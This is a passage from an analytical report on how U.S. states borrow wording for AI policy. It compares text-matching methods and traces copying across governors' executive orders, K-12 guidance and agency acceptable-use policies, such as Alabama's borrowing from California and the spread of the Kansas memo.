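Linder and colleagues applied alignment to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computing, so they used a search engine to pick the 500 most similar bills for each one. This still produced about 225 million alignments. The median score was 18, equivalent to six matching words, and only about 43,000 pairs scored above 1,000. A pair of tax credit bills from New Jersey and North Carolina scored 388. Both required taxpayers to take the credit in five equal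 installments, but New Jersey's bill used "renewable energy property" where North Carolina's used "facility".

To find out whether high scores meant similar policies, the researchers ran three tests against outside evidence. One used tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by subject. Among 1,000 bills from these tables, about 6% of the pairs from different states came from the same table. Pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to come from the same table, so precision was high, but recall was low because the method missed most same-table pairs. On a summary of precision and recall across all cutoffs, alignment scored 0.17, slightly better than the 0.15 for a much simpler method, the cosine of word counts. Random guessing scored 0.06.

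Another test drew on earlier research that used the order in which states adopted policies over 35 years to infer which states tend to follow which. Pairs of states with such a tie shared more text. Their total alignment scores were 0.44 standard deviations higher, or 46% higher in a second version of the model.

The remaining test compared the ideology of the bills' sponsors across about 90 million pairs of bills. Ideology made little difference to the typical pair's score, but the highest scores were much more common when the sponsors had similar views.

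These results support using alignment to measure how similar policies are, but they do not establish that one bill was copied from another. The tables group bills by subject, regardless of where the text came from. The map of ties relies on the timing of adoption, which can mislead when many states react to the same event.

Linder and colleagues then used the scores to compare the parties. Republican bills resembled Republican bills from other states more than Democratic bills resembled Democratic ones. About 0.66% of the Republican pairs scored above 100, against 0.43% of the Democratic pairs. Above 5,000, the Republican share was roughly twice the Democratic share, though at a cutoff of 1,000 the parties did not differ significantly. The researchers argue that Republican legislators pursue a broad conservative agenda that carries over easily from state to state, while Democrats represent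 a coalition whose priorities vary by state. But a group that supplies many conservative model bills, such as ALEC, could produce the same pattern. The data also end seven years before ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show which party copies more AI policy.

### Discounting standard legal phrases

All bills contain language unrelated to their policy. For example, a New Jersey bill on insurance for optometrists opens with standard wording that begins "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly". Fourteen words of it could match bills from other states, and that match would score 42 points, about twice the average for the whole dataset.

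The simplest remedy is to delete such passages in advance. Kim and colleagues listed section headings that usually introduce standard text and removed 26,055 of 175,736 subsections that had them. Linder and colleagues describe an earlier study of Congress by Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, in which people labeled examples of standard text and a statistical model learned to recognize the rest. Their own approach was to reduce the score of any match that looks like many other matches:

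$$S^* = S\,(1 - \bar{c})$$

$S$ is the original alignment score, and $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine similarity between the words in this match and those in 1,000 randomly chosen matches. A score of 100 falls to 90 if $\bar{c}$ is 0.1 and to 40 if it is 0.6.

Giving less weight to common wording helps researchers find shared policies, but it can also cause them to miss operative requirements. Penalties and enforcement powers often come in stock language, such as a sentence that allows the attorney general to sue, so researchers should check enforcement sections separately.

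A related problem is that drafters in each state reuse their own standard wording. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on more than 600 AI bills, reports that repetition within a state is common, while copying between states is rare and consists mostly of definitions. Linder and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding pairs of bills from the same state.

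### What a match cannot prove

A similarity score does not show which text was copied from the other. Jaccard, cosine and alignment scores are the same whether California's text is compared with New York's or the reverse. Dates often show the direction of copying, but not always. Pham and colleagues found bills from 2023 that resembled the Workday template, which became public only in March 2024. They could not tell whether legislators had received the template privately or whether the bills had helped shape it.

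Matching texts can also come from a shared third source. In a note to *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), Walker mentions an Arkansas price-control statute that seventeen states copied exactly or with minor changes. The Arkansas statute itself reproduced a model from the National Association of Retail Druggists. Text matching would link all eighteen states, and someone who didn't know about the druggists' model might credit Arkansas with the idea.

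AI may be a new shared source of matching text, since two offices that ask the same chatbot to draft a guideline could get similar sentences without either having seen the other's document. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* reports that 11 of 36 jurisdictions disclosed some use of AI in preparing their guidance.

Low scores are just as hard to interpret, because a lack of shared wording doesn't show that a state acted independently. A state could copy the whole approach of Colorado's law on high-risk AI but write every sentence afresh, and alignment would find almost nothing. Embeddings might flag the resemblance, but they would also flag a state that had reached the same idea by itself.

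Citation tracing can fill some of these gaps. Researchers search a document for the names of other states and for phrases such as "adapted from", then read each passage to see how it uses the other state's work. Wisconsin's school guidance, for example, describes material as "borrowed from" Washington, which shows which state copied from the other and that someone in Wisconsin had read Washington's text. A state's name alone is weaker evidence. Ohio's guidance mentions California only to note that a certain roadmap was written for California schools. Citation tracing also misses unacknowledged borrowing, and because statutes seldom credit their sources, it works better for guidelines than for laws.

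### From a match to a finding of copying

Before calling a match copying, a researcher should establish when each passage first appeared, which may be later than the date on the bill. Pham et al. and Kim et al. both analyzed only the latest version of each bill. If a legislator introduces a bill in January and adds a paragraph from another state in May, a comparison based on the January date could get the direction of copying backwards. Researchers can avoid this error by finding the earliest version of each bill that contains the shared words.

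The search for a common source should cover federal documents, older statutes and model bills. Journalists at USA Today and the Arizona Republic compared new legislation with known model bills from around the country, according to the Center for Public Integrity. This method works only for templates that someone has already found. If two states' texts resemble a third document more than they resemble each other, both probably drew on it or on something close to it.

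Distinctive wording is stronger evidence of copying than the amount of shared text. Two drafters working independently could both write "artificial intelligence system", but they are unlikely to make the same mistake, such as the wrong federal citation that Missouri legislators took from ALEC. Unusual legal tests are also good evidence. According to The Record, bills inspired by Workday's template let employers avoid the rules by stating that an AI tool is not a "controlling factor" in their decisions. Using that phrase in an exemption links a bill to the template more strongly than a similar definition of AI does.

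Legislators' staff, agency officials and lobbyists may remember which texts a drafter worked from, who sent them and why a clause changed. But they may have reasons to play down a company's role or exaggerate their own originality, so emails and marked-up drafts are better evidence than recollection. These records can also show whether the person who changed "shall" to "may" meant to remove the duty.

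## Governors' executive orders

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of State Executive Orders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a chart by a data privacy think tank, compares President Biden's October 2023 order with documents from California, Kansas, New Jersey, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Wisconsin. The Kansas document is a technology office's memo on generative AI, which the governor applied to the executive branch. Most of the eight state documents create a task force or assign agencies to study AI and make recommendations. The chart rates California's order the most prescriptive of the state orders and Wisconsin's the least.

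Biden's order came too late to be the common source of the state orders, though it includes virtually everything they require. Only Oregon acted after Biden did. Kansas acted in the summer, Wisconsin's governor signed in August and California's on September 6. Oklahoma's order followed on September 25, a week after Pennsylvania's and Virginia's, according to Government Technology, a trade publication. New Jersey's came on October 10. Older federal documents are more likely sources. The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) directs agencies to base their guidelines on two of them, the NIST AI RMF and the White House's 2022 statement of principles, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

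The governors of Alabama, Maryland, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Washington also signed orders in January and February 2024. Maryland's order created an AI subcabinet, according to PBS's *Washington state to develop guidelines for agencies using generative artificial intelligence*. Washington's called for guidelines on how agencies buy, use and monitor the technology. Massachusetts set up a strategic task force. *Rhode Island EO 24-06* (2024) created a task force, a chief data officer and a center to write AI policies. Mississippi followed in January 2025 with *Mississippi EO 1584*, which centers on an inventory of the state's AI systems. California added a second order, *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), on AI procurement.

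### What the clauses require

The same few parts recur in these orders. The table gives the strongest version of each part a score out of four on the test for an operative requirement.

| Part | Where it appears | Strongest version | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force or board | Alabama, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Wisconsin | New Jersey's co-chairs must report to the governor | 12 months | 3 |
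| Principles | Maryland, Pennsylvania | Maryland's use of AI must take account of harmful bias and include steps to reduce it | None | 2 |
| Inventory | Alabama, California, Mississippi | California's agencies must list their high-risk uses of generative AI | 60 days | 3 |
| Named official | Alabama, California, Oklahoma | Oklahoma's agency heads must each name one person to become an AI expert | November 1, 2023 | 3 |
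| Training | California, New Jersey, Pennsylvania | Four California agencies must offer training to state workers | July 2024 | 3 |
| Pilots | Alabama, California | California's agencies must "consider" pilot projects | July 2024 | 2 |
| Risk assessment | California, Rhode Island, Virginia | California's security agencies must analyze threats to energy infrastructure | March 2024 | 3 |

Deadlines account for most of the difference between strong and weak versions of the same part. California's order sets deadlines for ten assignments. The State of New Jersey's *Executive Order No. 346* gives its "purely advisory" task force 12 months but assigns six tasks to agencies with no deadlines. *Wisconsin Executive Order #211* (2023) has no deadlines, so its task force clause would score only two. A deadline doesn't always earn the point, because an agency that "considers" a pilot project by July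 2024 leaves nothing for an auditor to check.

None of the clauses in the table states a consequence for noncompliance. California's order ends by saying it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the state, and Alabama's has almost the same sentence, so a resident of either state can't sue over a missing inventory. The match is weak evidence of copying, because presidents have ended executive orders this way for decades.

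### Alabama's three sources

Governor Kay Ivey's *Alabama Executive Order No. 738* (2024) contains text that had already appeared in orders from three other states. Most of it matches California's. Alabama's order opens with seven recitals, the "whereas" paragraphs that give a governor's reasons, and four of them closely follow California's. The inventory clauses share 22 consecutive words, including a grammatical error in the instruction that agencies appoint "a senior level management personnel". Two drafters are unlikely to have made that mistake independently. A sentence about "sandboxes", the closed environments where agencies can test software, repeats 31 consecutive words.

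The changes are more revealing than the matches:

| Subject | California, September 2023 | Alabama, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "a significant leap forward" | "a significant step forward" |
| Its risks | "must be deployed and regulated carefully" | "must be deployed carefully" |
| Its purpose | "the equitable and timely delivery of services" | "the delivery of services" |
| Whom to consult on pilots | State workers or their organizations, civil society, academia, industry | State government, academia, industry |
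| Results of pilots | Pilots "shall measure" them | Pilots "should measure" them |
| Sandboxes | Ready by March 2024 | No date |

Alabama's version leaves out the original's references to regulation, equity, labor organizations and civil society. It also changes one "shall" to "should", so measuring whether a pilot helps residents and employees is recommended but not required.

Some of Alabama's requirements are stricter than California's. Its inventory covers every instance of generative AI that an agency is developing, using or buying, whereas California's covers only high-risk uses. Alabama's order specifies what each entry must contain, including the vendor and any steps the agency took to ensure safe use, and sets a deadline of May 1, 2024. It also requires agencies to report the results of their pilots, which California's order does not. But California makes a manager responsible for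 keeping the inventory up to date, while Alabama's agencies send theirs once, to a task force that dissolves when it submits its report.

The instructions to Alabama's task force match the State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 2023-24* (2023). Both orders call for a governance framework with "special attention paid to" data management, model development, model monitoring and human oversight, and both explain each of the four in parentheses. The wording is identical for about 60 consecutive words, not counting the list numbers. Alabama's order uses "GenAI" everywhere else, but this passage has "AI data", "AI models" and "AI systems", as Oklahoma's does. Oklahoma asked its task force to develop and implement the framework, while Alabama asked only for its development.

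Copying is a more likely explanation for the Oklahoma passage than a shared template, because the match extends beyond the list to the surrounding instructions, such as the request to "study, evaluate, and develop policy and administrative recommendations". A template is still possible, since a list this generic might have come from a consultant or a chatbot.

The third source is Pennsylvania. The sentence Kohler quotes from Governor Shapiro's order, about a "governance structure that ensures transparency, tests for bias", reappears in Alabama's recitals. It is not a requirement in either state.

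Ivey is a Republican, but two of the three governors whose orders hers resembles, Gavin Newsom and Josh Shapiro, are Democrats. The third, Oklahoma's Kevin Stitt, is a Republican. Party may increasingly limit where legislators look for AI bills to borrow. In early 2024 it may have influenced how a governor's office edited a borrowed order about the state's own agencies, but it didn't prevent the borrowing.

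Alabama's order omits several of the more demanding assignments in California's. California told agencies to write criteria for judging a tool's impact on vulnerable communities, which agencies must consider when deciding whether to deploy it. It also ordered new contract terms and asked its security agencies to recommend how to test and monitor AI systems for "unintended behavior" and keep them "under effective human control". This last clause is the part of the order closest to the concerns behind later laws on frontier models. Alabama kept the parts of California's order that help a state identify the software it has and try out more.

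Alabama's and Washington's orders share a recital with California's. California's order calls the state workforce "vital to California's continued prosperity" and seeks to harness generative AI for its benefit. Alabama's order changes only the state's name. Washington's order, as quoted in the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Directive on Implementation of New Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Represented Employees*, adds "in an ethical and equitable way." Washington's governor signed nine days before Alabama's, so this sentence alone doesn't show whether Alabama copied it from California or from Washington with the added phrase removed.

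### Oregon, Wisconsin and New Jersey

Wisconsin's order uses the unusual phrase "advisory action plan", but Oregon's does not, although the Future of Privacy Forum chart describes both states as ordering a task force to develop one. According to *Oregon State Government Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (Woods, 2024), a presentation to legislators, Oregon's order gives instructions to "recommend an action plan" containing "concrete executive actions, policies, and investments". The shared phrase comes from the chart's summaries, so it is not evidence that one state copied the other.

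The assignments differ too. Wisconsin's task force had to study how generative AI would affect the labor market, key industries and workers' skills, while Oregon's council had to work out how state employees should use AI. Oregon's council members needed "a commitment to data ethics and data equity", and the council had two deadlines, while Wisconsin's task force had none. Oregon's drafters could have read Wisconsin's order, which came three months earlier, but nothing in the wording suggests that they borrowed from it.

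New Jersey's order is a more plausible source for Oregon's. One of its recitals states the aim to "foster an environment for innovation while protecting individual and civil rights". Seven weeks later, Governor Tina Kotek used the same words, with "also" inserted before "protecting", in the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Establishes Oregon State Government AI Advisory Council*. New Jersey's order calls for AI to be adopted in line with the state's "policies, goals, and values", and Oregon's calls for a plan that aligns with the same three things in the same sequence. Someone in Kotek's office had probably seen New Jersey's text, or both offices had seen a third text. The shared wording imposes no duties, and the two orders differ in their deadlines, members, subject and instructions.

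Oregon's later work draws more openly on other states' documents. The Oregon State Government AI Advisory Council's *Agenda* (2024) for June 11 includes a benchmark report in which staff compared 24 governments, from Australia and the European Union to Boston and Idaho, across 13 policy categories. Wisconsin is not among the 24. The report describes Oregon as "well positioned to take advantage of the progress made by other states", and its references include the California, New Jersey, Maryland and Massachusetts orders.

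Staff learned mainly what other governments had published. They measured the breadth of a government's policies by counting the categories covered, and the depth by counting words. A state that pasted in another state's preamble would therefore score higher on depth. The report is meant to offer lessons from "proven methodologies and successful outcomes", but its comparison does not include outcomes.

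### Definitions that stay at home

Governors' offices borrowed reasons and instructions more readily than definitions. Madeliene Dwyer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, reviewed the AI orders of 13 states and Washington, D.C. She found that states generally had their own definitions of AI and that only a few pointed to a common federal one, according to StateScoop's *Analysis of state AI orders reveals care, inconsistency*. The orders were more alike in acknowledging that AI could do harm, suggesting that agencies start with pilot projects, and putting planning ahead of wide use. AI bills seem to follow the opposite pattern, since *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* found little copying between states, and most of what was copied was definitions.

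Differences in definitions affect which systems an order covers. Pennsylvania's order, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum chart, defines generative AI as tools that "use predictive algorithms to create new content". Mississippi's defines AI more broadly, as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", according to Mississippi ITS's *Instructions for Completing the 2025 State Agency Inventory of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That wording is almost identical to a definition Congress enacted in 2020. Mississippi's definition would cover a program that scores benefit claims for likely fraud, but Pennsylvania's would not, because the program creates no content.

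Alabama's order does not define generative AI. California's order describes it in passing as "generating novel text, images, and other content", but Alabama's version of that recital omits the description. Alabama's agencies therefore had to list "all instances of GenAI" without any guidance in the order on what qualified. The task force's chair could have supplied a definition on the reporting form. Otherwise, each agency would have been able to decide what to count, even though the clause specified who had to act, by what date and what contents were required.

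Dwyer recommended that states align their definitions and require risk management, including monitoring before and after an agency starts using a system. She named California, Pennsylvania and Washington as states worth emulating. She also found that only Maryland, Oregon and Washington explicitly made civil rights a priority. New Jersey's recital also mentions civil rights, in the same words that Kotek later used in Oregon, so the count of three depends on how much emphasis is needed to make something a priority.

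### What came of the orders

Governors may have copied the form of AI policy (a preamble, a committee and a report) but little of its substance. A task force may also have been a sensible first step in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and few governors could have known which agencies were using it. The results of the orders give some support to both interpretations.

New Jersey's order produced results quickly, though the first ones did not come from its task force. Governor Phil Murphy signed the order in October 2023 and announced a generative AI policy for state employees in November. The New Jersey Governor's Office attributes that policy, later employee training and a chatbot called the NJ AI Assistant to the order. The policy and the training fulfilled two of the undated assignments to agencies, which score only two points each. The task force submitted its report to Murphy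 in 2024, months after the policy gave employees rules to follow, and identified ways to use AI responsibly and to promote economic growth.

Oregon relied on its council, and the work took longer. Kotek signed the order in November 2023, and the council first met in March 2024. By the end of May, 34 of the 48 agencies that staff surveyed had at least explored AI tools, but only two had published any guidance, according to the Oregon State Government AI Advisory Council. The council met both of its deadlines, producing a recommended framework in September 2024 and a final plan dated February 11, 2025, more than 14 months after the order. The plan has 74 recommendations, according to Government Technology's *Oregon AI Advisory Council Unveils Its AI Action Plan*. The Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Announces Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes it as recommending executive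 actions to develop frameworks for governance and security, so the order's main product was advice to write the frameworks.

Oregon's interim guidance was a firmer result, since an auditor can check whether agencies filed the form it requires. Agencies must consult and file the form before they invest in AI or start a pilot, according to *Oregon State Government Artificial Intelligence Council Update*, which Woods (2024) presented to legislators that December. Yet in 2026 the Oregon Legislature took up a bill to create another advisory body, a commission that would review literature and report on the long-term implications of AI in state government. An amendment confined the commission's work to the state's internal use of AI, according to the *HB 4103 A Staff Measure Summary*.

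The shorter-lived task forces also completed their work. Oklahoma's submitted its report on December 29, 2023, two days before the deadline, according to MultiState's *Oklahoma AI Policy Overview* (2024). The recommendations emphasized efficient government and support for business. Stitt said that AI could save money by "cutting redundant positions", according to The McCarville Report's *Stitt's AI Task Force Releases Recommendations*. His order had asked for the same four-part governance framework as Alabama's, including human oversight, so the wording of an order is a poor guide to what a governor will emphasize once the task force reports. Wisconsin's task force finished an action plan after about a year of meetings, though it had no deadline.

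A recital can be useful. The Washington Office of Financial Management quoted the sentence about the workforce, which originated in California, as background to a directive whose requirements are meant to give labor unions ample time to review any use of generative AI that would bring consequential change. The sentence scores zero on its own, and the office might have issued the directive without it, but it gave officials something from the governor to cite.

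These cases support the more favorable view of the orders where a governor also assigned work directly to agencies, as Murphy did. In Oregon and Wisconsin, where the order created only a study group, the group first produced more advice. This comparison rests on a handful of states that differ in many other ways, so it can't show that the orders caused the rules that followed. Some states wrote rules without an order. Oregon's benchmark report ranked California, Ohio and Vermont highest by number of AI documents published, but neither Ohio nor Vermont is on the National Governors Association's April 2025 list of states whose governors had issued AI orders. Ohio's administrative services department wrote that state's rules, and a statute created Vermont's AI division.

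## Guidelines for agencies and schools

School guidance is the best-measured case of copying in state AI policy. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, by Shahan Ali Memon and colleagues at the University of Washington, covers 1,539 pages of AI guidance from 35 state education departments and Puerto Rico. The documents range from two pages in Hawaii to 408 in Illinois. Two of the researchers answered the same 30 questions about each document, such as whether it mentions funding. The team also traced 5,351 references to 328 sources and compared the documents' wording.

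### TeachAI and the early states

TeachAI, an initiative that the computer science nonprofit Code.org helped launch, publishes a toolkit of sample texts on AI for schools. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI. The same number cite the U.S. Department of Education, and 29 cite the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a federal law on student privacy. Beyond a few such sources, the documents' citations overlap little. Two-thirds of the 328 sources appear in only one document, and on average, two jurisdictions share about one in eight of the sources that either cites.

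Lists of sources from states in the same region are no more alike than lists from states far apart. The test did not compare wording, so two neighboring states could have copied sentences from each other without affecting the result.

States also cite one another. Memon and colleagues found 61 such citations in 21 of the documents, but 53 only point readers to another state's work, in a footnote or a list of resources. The other eight are explicit adoptions, where a state uses something specific from another state and credits it. For example, North Carolina and Ohio both built on Washington's "Human–AI–Human" model, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's roadmap for introducing AI. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington all published early and are among the most cited states. But only four states cite California, which was the second to publish, in September 2023. The paper discloses that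 Memon helped write Washington's guidance. This should have little effect on the number of citations, but it could affect how they were sorted into adoptions and references, which takes some judgment.

Some of the heaviest borrowing came from TeachAI. Wyoming used its template word for word, according to Memon and colleagues, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. TeachAI describes its *Sample Guidance* as illustrative and "not a definitive model". The Wyoming Department of Education also reports local input from seven groups, including librarians, principals and school board members. An advisory panel can approve text that somebody else wrote, so a state can consult locally and still copy its guidance.

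A firm rule in a template can lose its force when a state passes it on. TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* includes a template letter to staff that prohibits staff and students from entering confidential information into unauthorized AI tools, such as those without an approved data privacy agreement. This rule scores three on the four-part test for an operative requirement, because it specifies who must comply, what they may not do and how to tell which tools are off limits, but sets no consequence. If a state recommends the letter to its districts, the rule still takes effect only where a district or school adopts it. Government Technology's *Wyoming Education Department Issues Guidance on AI* notes that Wyoming's districts must still write their own policies. The Wyoming Department of Education's *Guidance for AI Policy Development* (2024) advises them on how to do so, but its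 clause about a team that "should assist in determining the trajectory of AI implementation" scores only one on the same test.

### What 6,239 shared phrases can show

Memon and colleagues counted 6,239 ten-word phrases that the school documents share. These phrases overlap, so the count can make the copying seem more extensive than it is. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, so about 70 such passages would account for the whole total, in a collection of more than 1,500 pages.

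The researchers also found 88 shared sentences that passed their cutoff for verbatim text. If each had 25 words and they formed one unbroken block, they would produce about 2,200 of the ten-word phrases. Much of the overlap probably comes from lists, headings, partly edited sentences and the names of laws. For example, two states that both mention "the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA)" share seven ten-word phrases, even if neither state's writers have read the other's guidance.

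The count is good evidence that states reuse text. Like any similarity measure, though, it doesn't show who wrote a passage first or whether the passage imposes a duty. Dates would help establish who wrote it first, but 72% of the documents have no version history. The West Virginia Department of Education's *Guidance, Considerations, and Intentions for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is among those that have one.

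### Topics that nearly every state covers

| Subject | Share of the 36 documents that address it |
|---|---|
| Data privacy | 97% |
| Algorithmic bias | 97% |
| Training for teachers | 92% |
| Evaluating vendors | 83% |
| A plan or timeline | 56% |
| Funding | 47% |
| A commitment to review the guidance | 47% |
| Instructions for technology staff | 33% |

New Jersey's three-page document is the only one that covers neither privacy nor bias. The other documents could agree on privacy without copying, because a federal law, FERPA, already required schools to protect student records. Copying is a more plausible explanation for the agreement on bias, though bias was also a standard concern about AI years before ChatGPT.

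The percentages overstate the practical help, since a document counts as covering a subject even if it mentions it only briefly. Most documents mention evaluating vendors, but Memon and colleagues single out only Montana, Michigan and North Carolina for rubrics that a district could use directly. Most mention training for teachers without specifying who should run it or what it should achieve. Oklahoma assigns "District Technology Teams" to develop AI policy but doesn't say which employees should be responsible for the work. Rhode Island's advice to put a maximum price in AI contracts is one of the few concrete suggestions about money. The Learning Agency's *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (2026) similarly criticizes guidance that leaves districts to "wade through the sea of AI-powered tools" themselves.

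Leaving guidance open is defensible because detailed instructions can overburden a small district and go out of date quickly. A school with no technology staff may also need different rules from a large suburban system. The Illinois State Board of Education, whose guidance is the longest, presents it as help for districts using AI with "care, purpose, and local judgment". Agencies can also issue guidance faster than legislatures can pass laws. Of the eight states whose guidance discusses the harms of AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners), five had passed no law on such chatbots.

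Memon and colleagues accept much of this but reply that guidance can be specific because it isn't binding and is easy to revise. This seems right. A district that dislikes Rhode Island's price cap can ignore it, but a paragraph on preparing students for the future doesn't help a district that has no idea how to budget for AI. Ohio's model policy also combines detail with flexibility, because a district can adopt the text as it stands or change it. The case for general guidance also depends on districts filling in what the state leaves out, but in a 2026 survey cited in the study, only 18% of educators said they had received formal guidance on AI from school administrators.

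### The Kansas memo and its descendants

States can set firmer rules for their own employees than for school districts. Kansas issued a memo on its workforce's use of generative AI on May 19, 2023 and revised it that July. In StateScoop's *Kansas’ generative AI policy sets flexible guardrails*, Jeff Maxon, the state's interim technology chief, explained that other states were setting up task forces, but he thought the technology was moving too fast to wait for one. He had also seen a chatbot recommend a Topeka barbecue restaurant that had been closed for six years. In August, Governor Laura Kelly directed executive agencies to adopt the policy, according to the Kansas Governor's Office's *Kelly Administration Implements Forward-Thinking Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023).

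The State of Kansas' three-page *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) requires "knowledgeable human operators" to review AI output for accuracy, appropriateness, privacy and security before anyone acts on it or passes it on. Employees may not use AI responses verbatim, assume they are true, treat them as the only source, issue them as official statements, rely on them alone for final decisions or use them to impersonate anyone. They also may not enter restricted information, copyrighted material or anything unfit for public release into AI tools. Agency heads must set up compliance procedures, but the policy includes no penalty for violations.

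*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) had already collected 41 policy documents that required or recommended some form of human review. But the Kansas policy can be traced by its wording, which appears in at least four later state policies, none of which credits Kansas.

- The Arizona Department of Administration's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2024) repeats 18 consecutive words of the review sentence.
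- The Kentucky Commonwealth Office of Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) has the same six prohibitions in the same order. Its review sentence also opens with the same redundant phrase, "Responses generated from generative AI outputs".
- The State of Iowa's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) has the ban on verbatim use and a similar list of the work that the policy covers. Both states introduce examples of written documents with "i.e." where they mean "e.g."
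- The Alabama Office of Information Technology's *Alabama Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) rewrites almost every sentence. It keeps most of the prohibitions, and an unusual demand that contractors building software with AI "demonstrate" control over what goes into it.

An older text could lie behind all five, but Kansas's is the earliest of them and the closest thing to a common ancestor.

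The later states edited what they took, sometimes in ways that change the rule. Kansas bans relying *solely* on AI for final decisions. Kentucky left out "solely", so its agencies may not rely on AI for final decisions at all, although another clause requires them to explain the part AI played in any decision. Kansas bans entering material that is "inappropriate for public release". Kentucky bans entering material that is not available to the public, which would rule out even a harmless unpublished draft. Arizona loosened the rule and allows such material in tools that the state has approved for the purpose.

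Kansas has since reversed several of these rules. Kansas ITEC's *AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), from the state's Information Technology Executive Council, cancels the 2023 memo and drops the ban on verbatim use. The ban was odd because an employee could comply by changing one word but couldn't send out an accurate one-line summary unedited. Iowa and Kentucky copied the ban in 2025, and their policies still contain it.

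Arizona had borrowed from Kansas's first memo, directly or indirectly, and two years later Kansas may have borrowed from Arizona. The statement of purpose in Kansas's new policy begins with the same 12 words as Arizona's, and both end with "accuracy and efficiency in public service". The two policies also share 14 consecutive words in a clause on checking that vendors have licensed their training data.

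Kentucky's policy also resembles Arizona's. A sentence on how AI systems reflect the biases of their training material is identical for 35 words. But Arizona tells agencies that they "should consider" its principles, while Kentucky's agencies "must adhere to" theirs. A copying state can therefore turn advice into a duty, as well as weaken a borrowed verb as Alabama's governor's office did in its executive order. Kentucky's definition of an AI system stops mid-sentence, at a semicolon, which looks like a mistake in pasting from a longer text.

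### Borrowing from cities

*City of Boston Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (Garces, 2023) set out rules for Boston's employees on May 18, one day before Kansas first issued its memo. The two documents share almost no wording and differ in attitude, since Boston urged its staff to experiment. Both require someone to check AI output and prohibit entering confidential information in prompts, but any office might have written those two rules on its own.

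Boston's text reached Washington State within three months. *Interim Guidelines for Purposeful and Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the state's technology agency, WaTech, thanks Boston, Seattle and Washington State University by name. Boston told employees to fact-check all AI content, "especially if it will be used in public communication or decision making". Washington's version uses nearly the same words but says the content "should be" reviewed. Washington also extended Boston's sample credit lines. One Boston example says only that Google Bard summarized a text, while Washington's version adds the prompt and the name of the person who reviewed the summary.

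Washington's rule on confidential data is worded even more softly, which understates a duty that is already binding. Agencies are only "strongly advised" not to put non-public information into public AI tools. But the guidelines also quote a state ethics law that forbids employees to disclose confidential information to anyone not entitled to it, including companies. An employee who pastes a confidential file into a public chatbot may be breaking that law.

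Arizona seems to have used Boston's text too, without crediting it. Its list of values starts with Boston's first four headings, in the same order: empowerment, inclusion and respect, transparency and accountability, and innovation and risk management. Where Boston wrote, "We embrace a culture of responsible experimentation, where we maintain control", Arizona has "We embrace responsible experimentation that maintains control". Arizona's policy therefore combines principles that resemble a city's with a review rule from another state.

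Garces wrote that policies and standards should eventually replace his guidelines, and the City of Boston has since adopted a policy. Washington added an AI policy for state agencies in 2025, but the state's 2023 guidelines remain in circulation. MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments* recommends these guidelines, which drew on two cities' rules, as a model for other cities and counties.

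### What the policies require of employees

The policies differ most on approval and disclosure. All of them restrict data entry and call for some form of human review.

| Policy | Entering data | Human review | Disclosure | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas, 2023 (cancelled) | No restricted, copyrighted or unreleasable material | By a knowledgeable person, before use | AI-written code | None for employees' own use |
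| Washington, 2023 | Advice against putting non-public data in public tools | Content "should" get a fact-check | Official content "should" carry a label | Written authorization if non-public data is involved |
| Arizona, 2024 | No confidential data in public tools | Same as Kansas, 2023 | Users must name the tool | Written authorization before an agency deploys a system |
| Alabama, 2025 | No copyrighted or unreleasable material | By a trained person, who must also consider fairness | All AI output | Written authorization for contractors' use |
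| Iowa, 2025 | Sensitive data only with written authorization | Thorough, and suited to the task | AI-written code | Written approval for free tools |
| Kentucky, 2025 | Only material available to the public | Before use, and before any consequential decision | A conspicuous disclaimer every time | Central approval of each agency's procedures; no high-risk systems |
| Kansas, 2026 | Sensitive data if the tool does not keep it or train on it, among other conditions | Before use, or by periodic checks where that isn't feasible | Public-facing output and AI-written code | Agency head's permission to share sensitive input or output |

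Kansas's two AI policies show how much a state can change its own rules in three years. The 2023 policy barred nearly everything useful as input. Under the 2026 policy, what can be entered depends on whether the tool retains the data and whether the agency can delete it and see the logs. The new policy also covers AI agents, which the 2023 policy that other states copied did not. Agents must work within "explicitly defined scopes of authority", and agencies must be able to shut a system down.

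Some rules have no obvious model elsewhere. Iowa requires state chatbots to always let users switch to a human. The State of Oregon (2025) tells its employees not to use AI to translate speech at public meetings, because federal and state law require equal access to government information, and it names the Microsoft products concerned. Someone who had to apply these laws in Oregon probably wrote that rule, and compliance is easy to check. The California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI*, revised in February 2026, has a rule that is much harder to apply, which bars using AI to generate "information that lacks broad factual verification or consensus".

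### Citing the NIST framework

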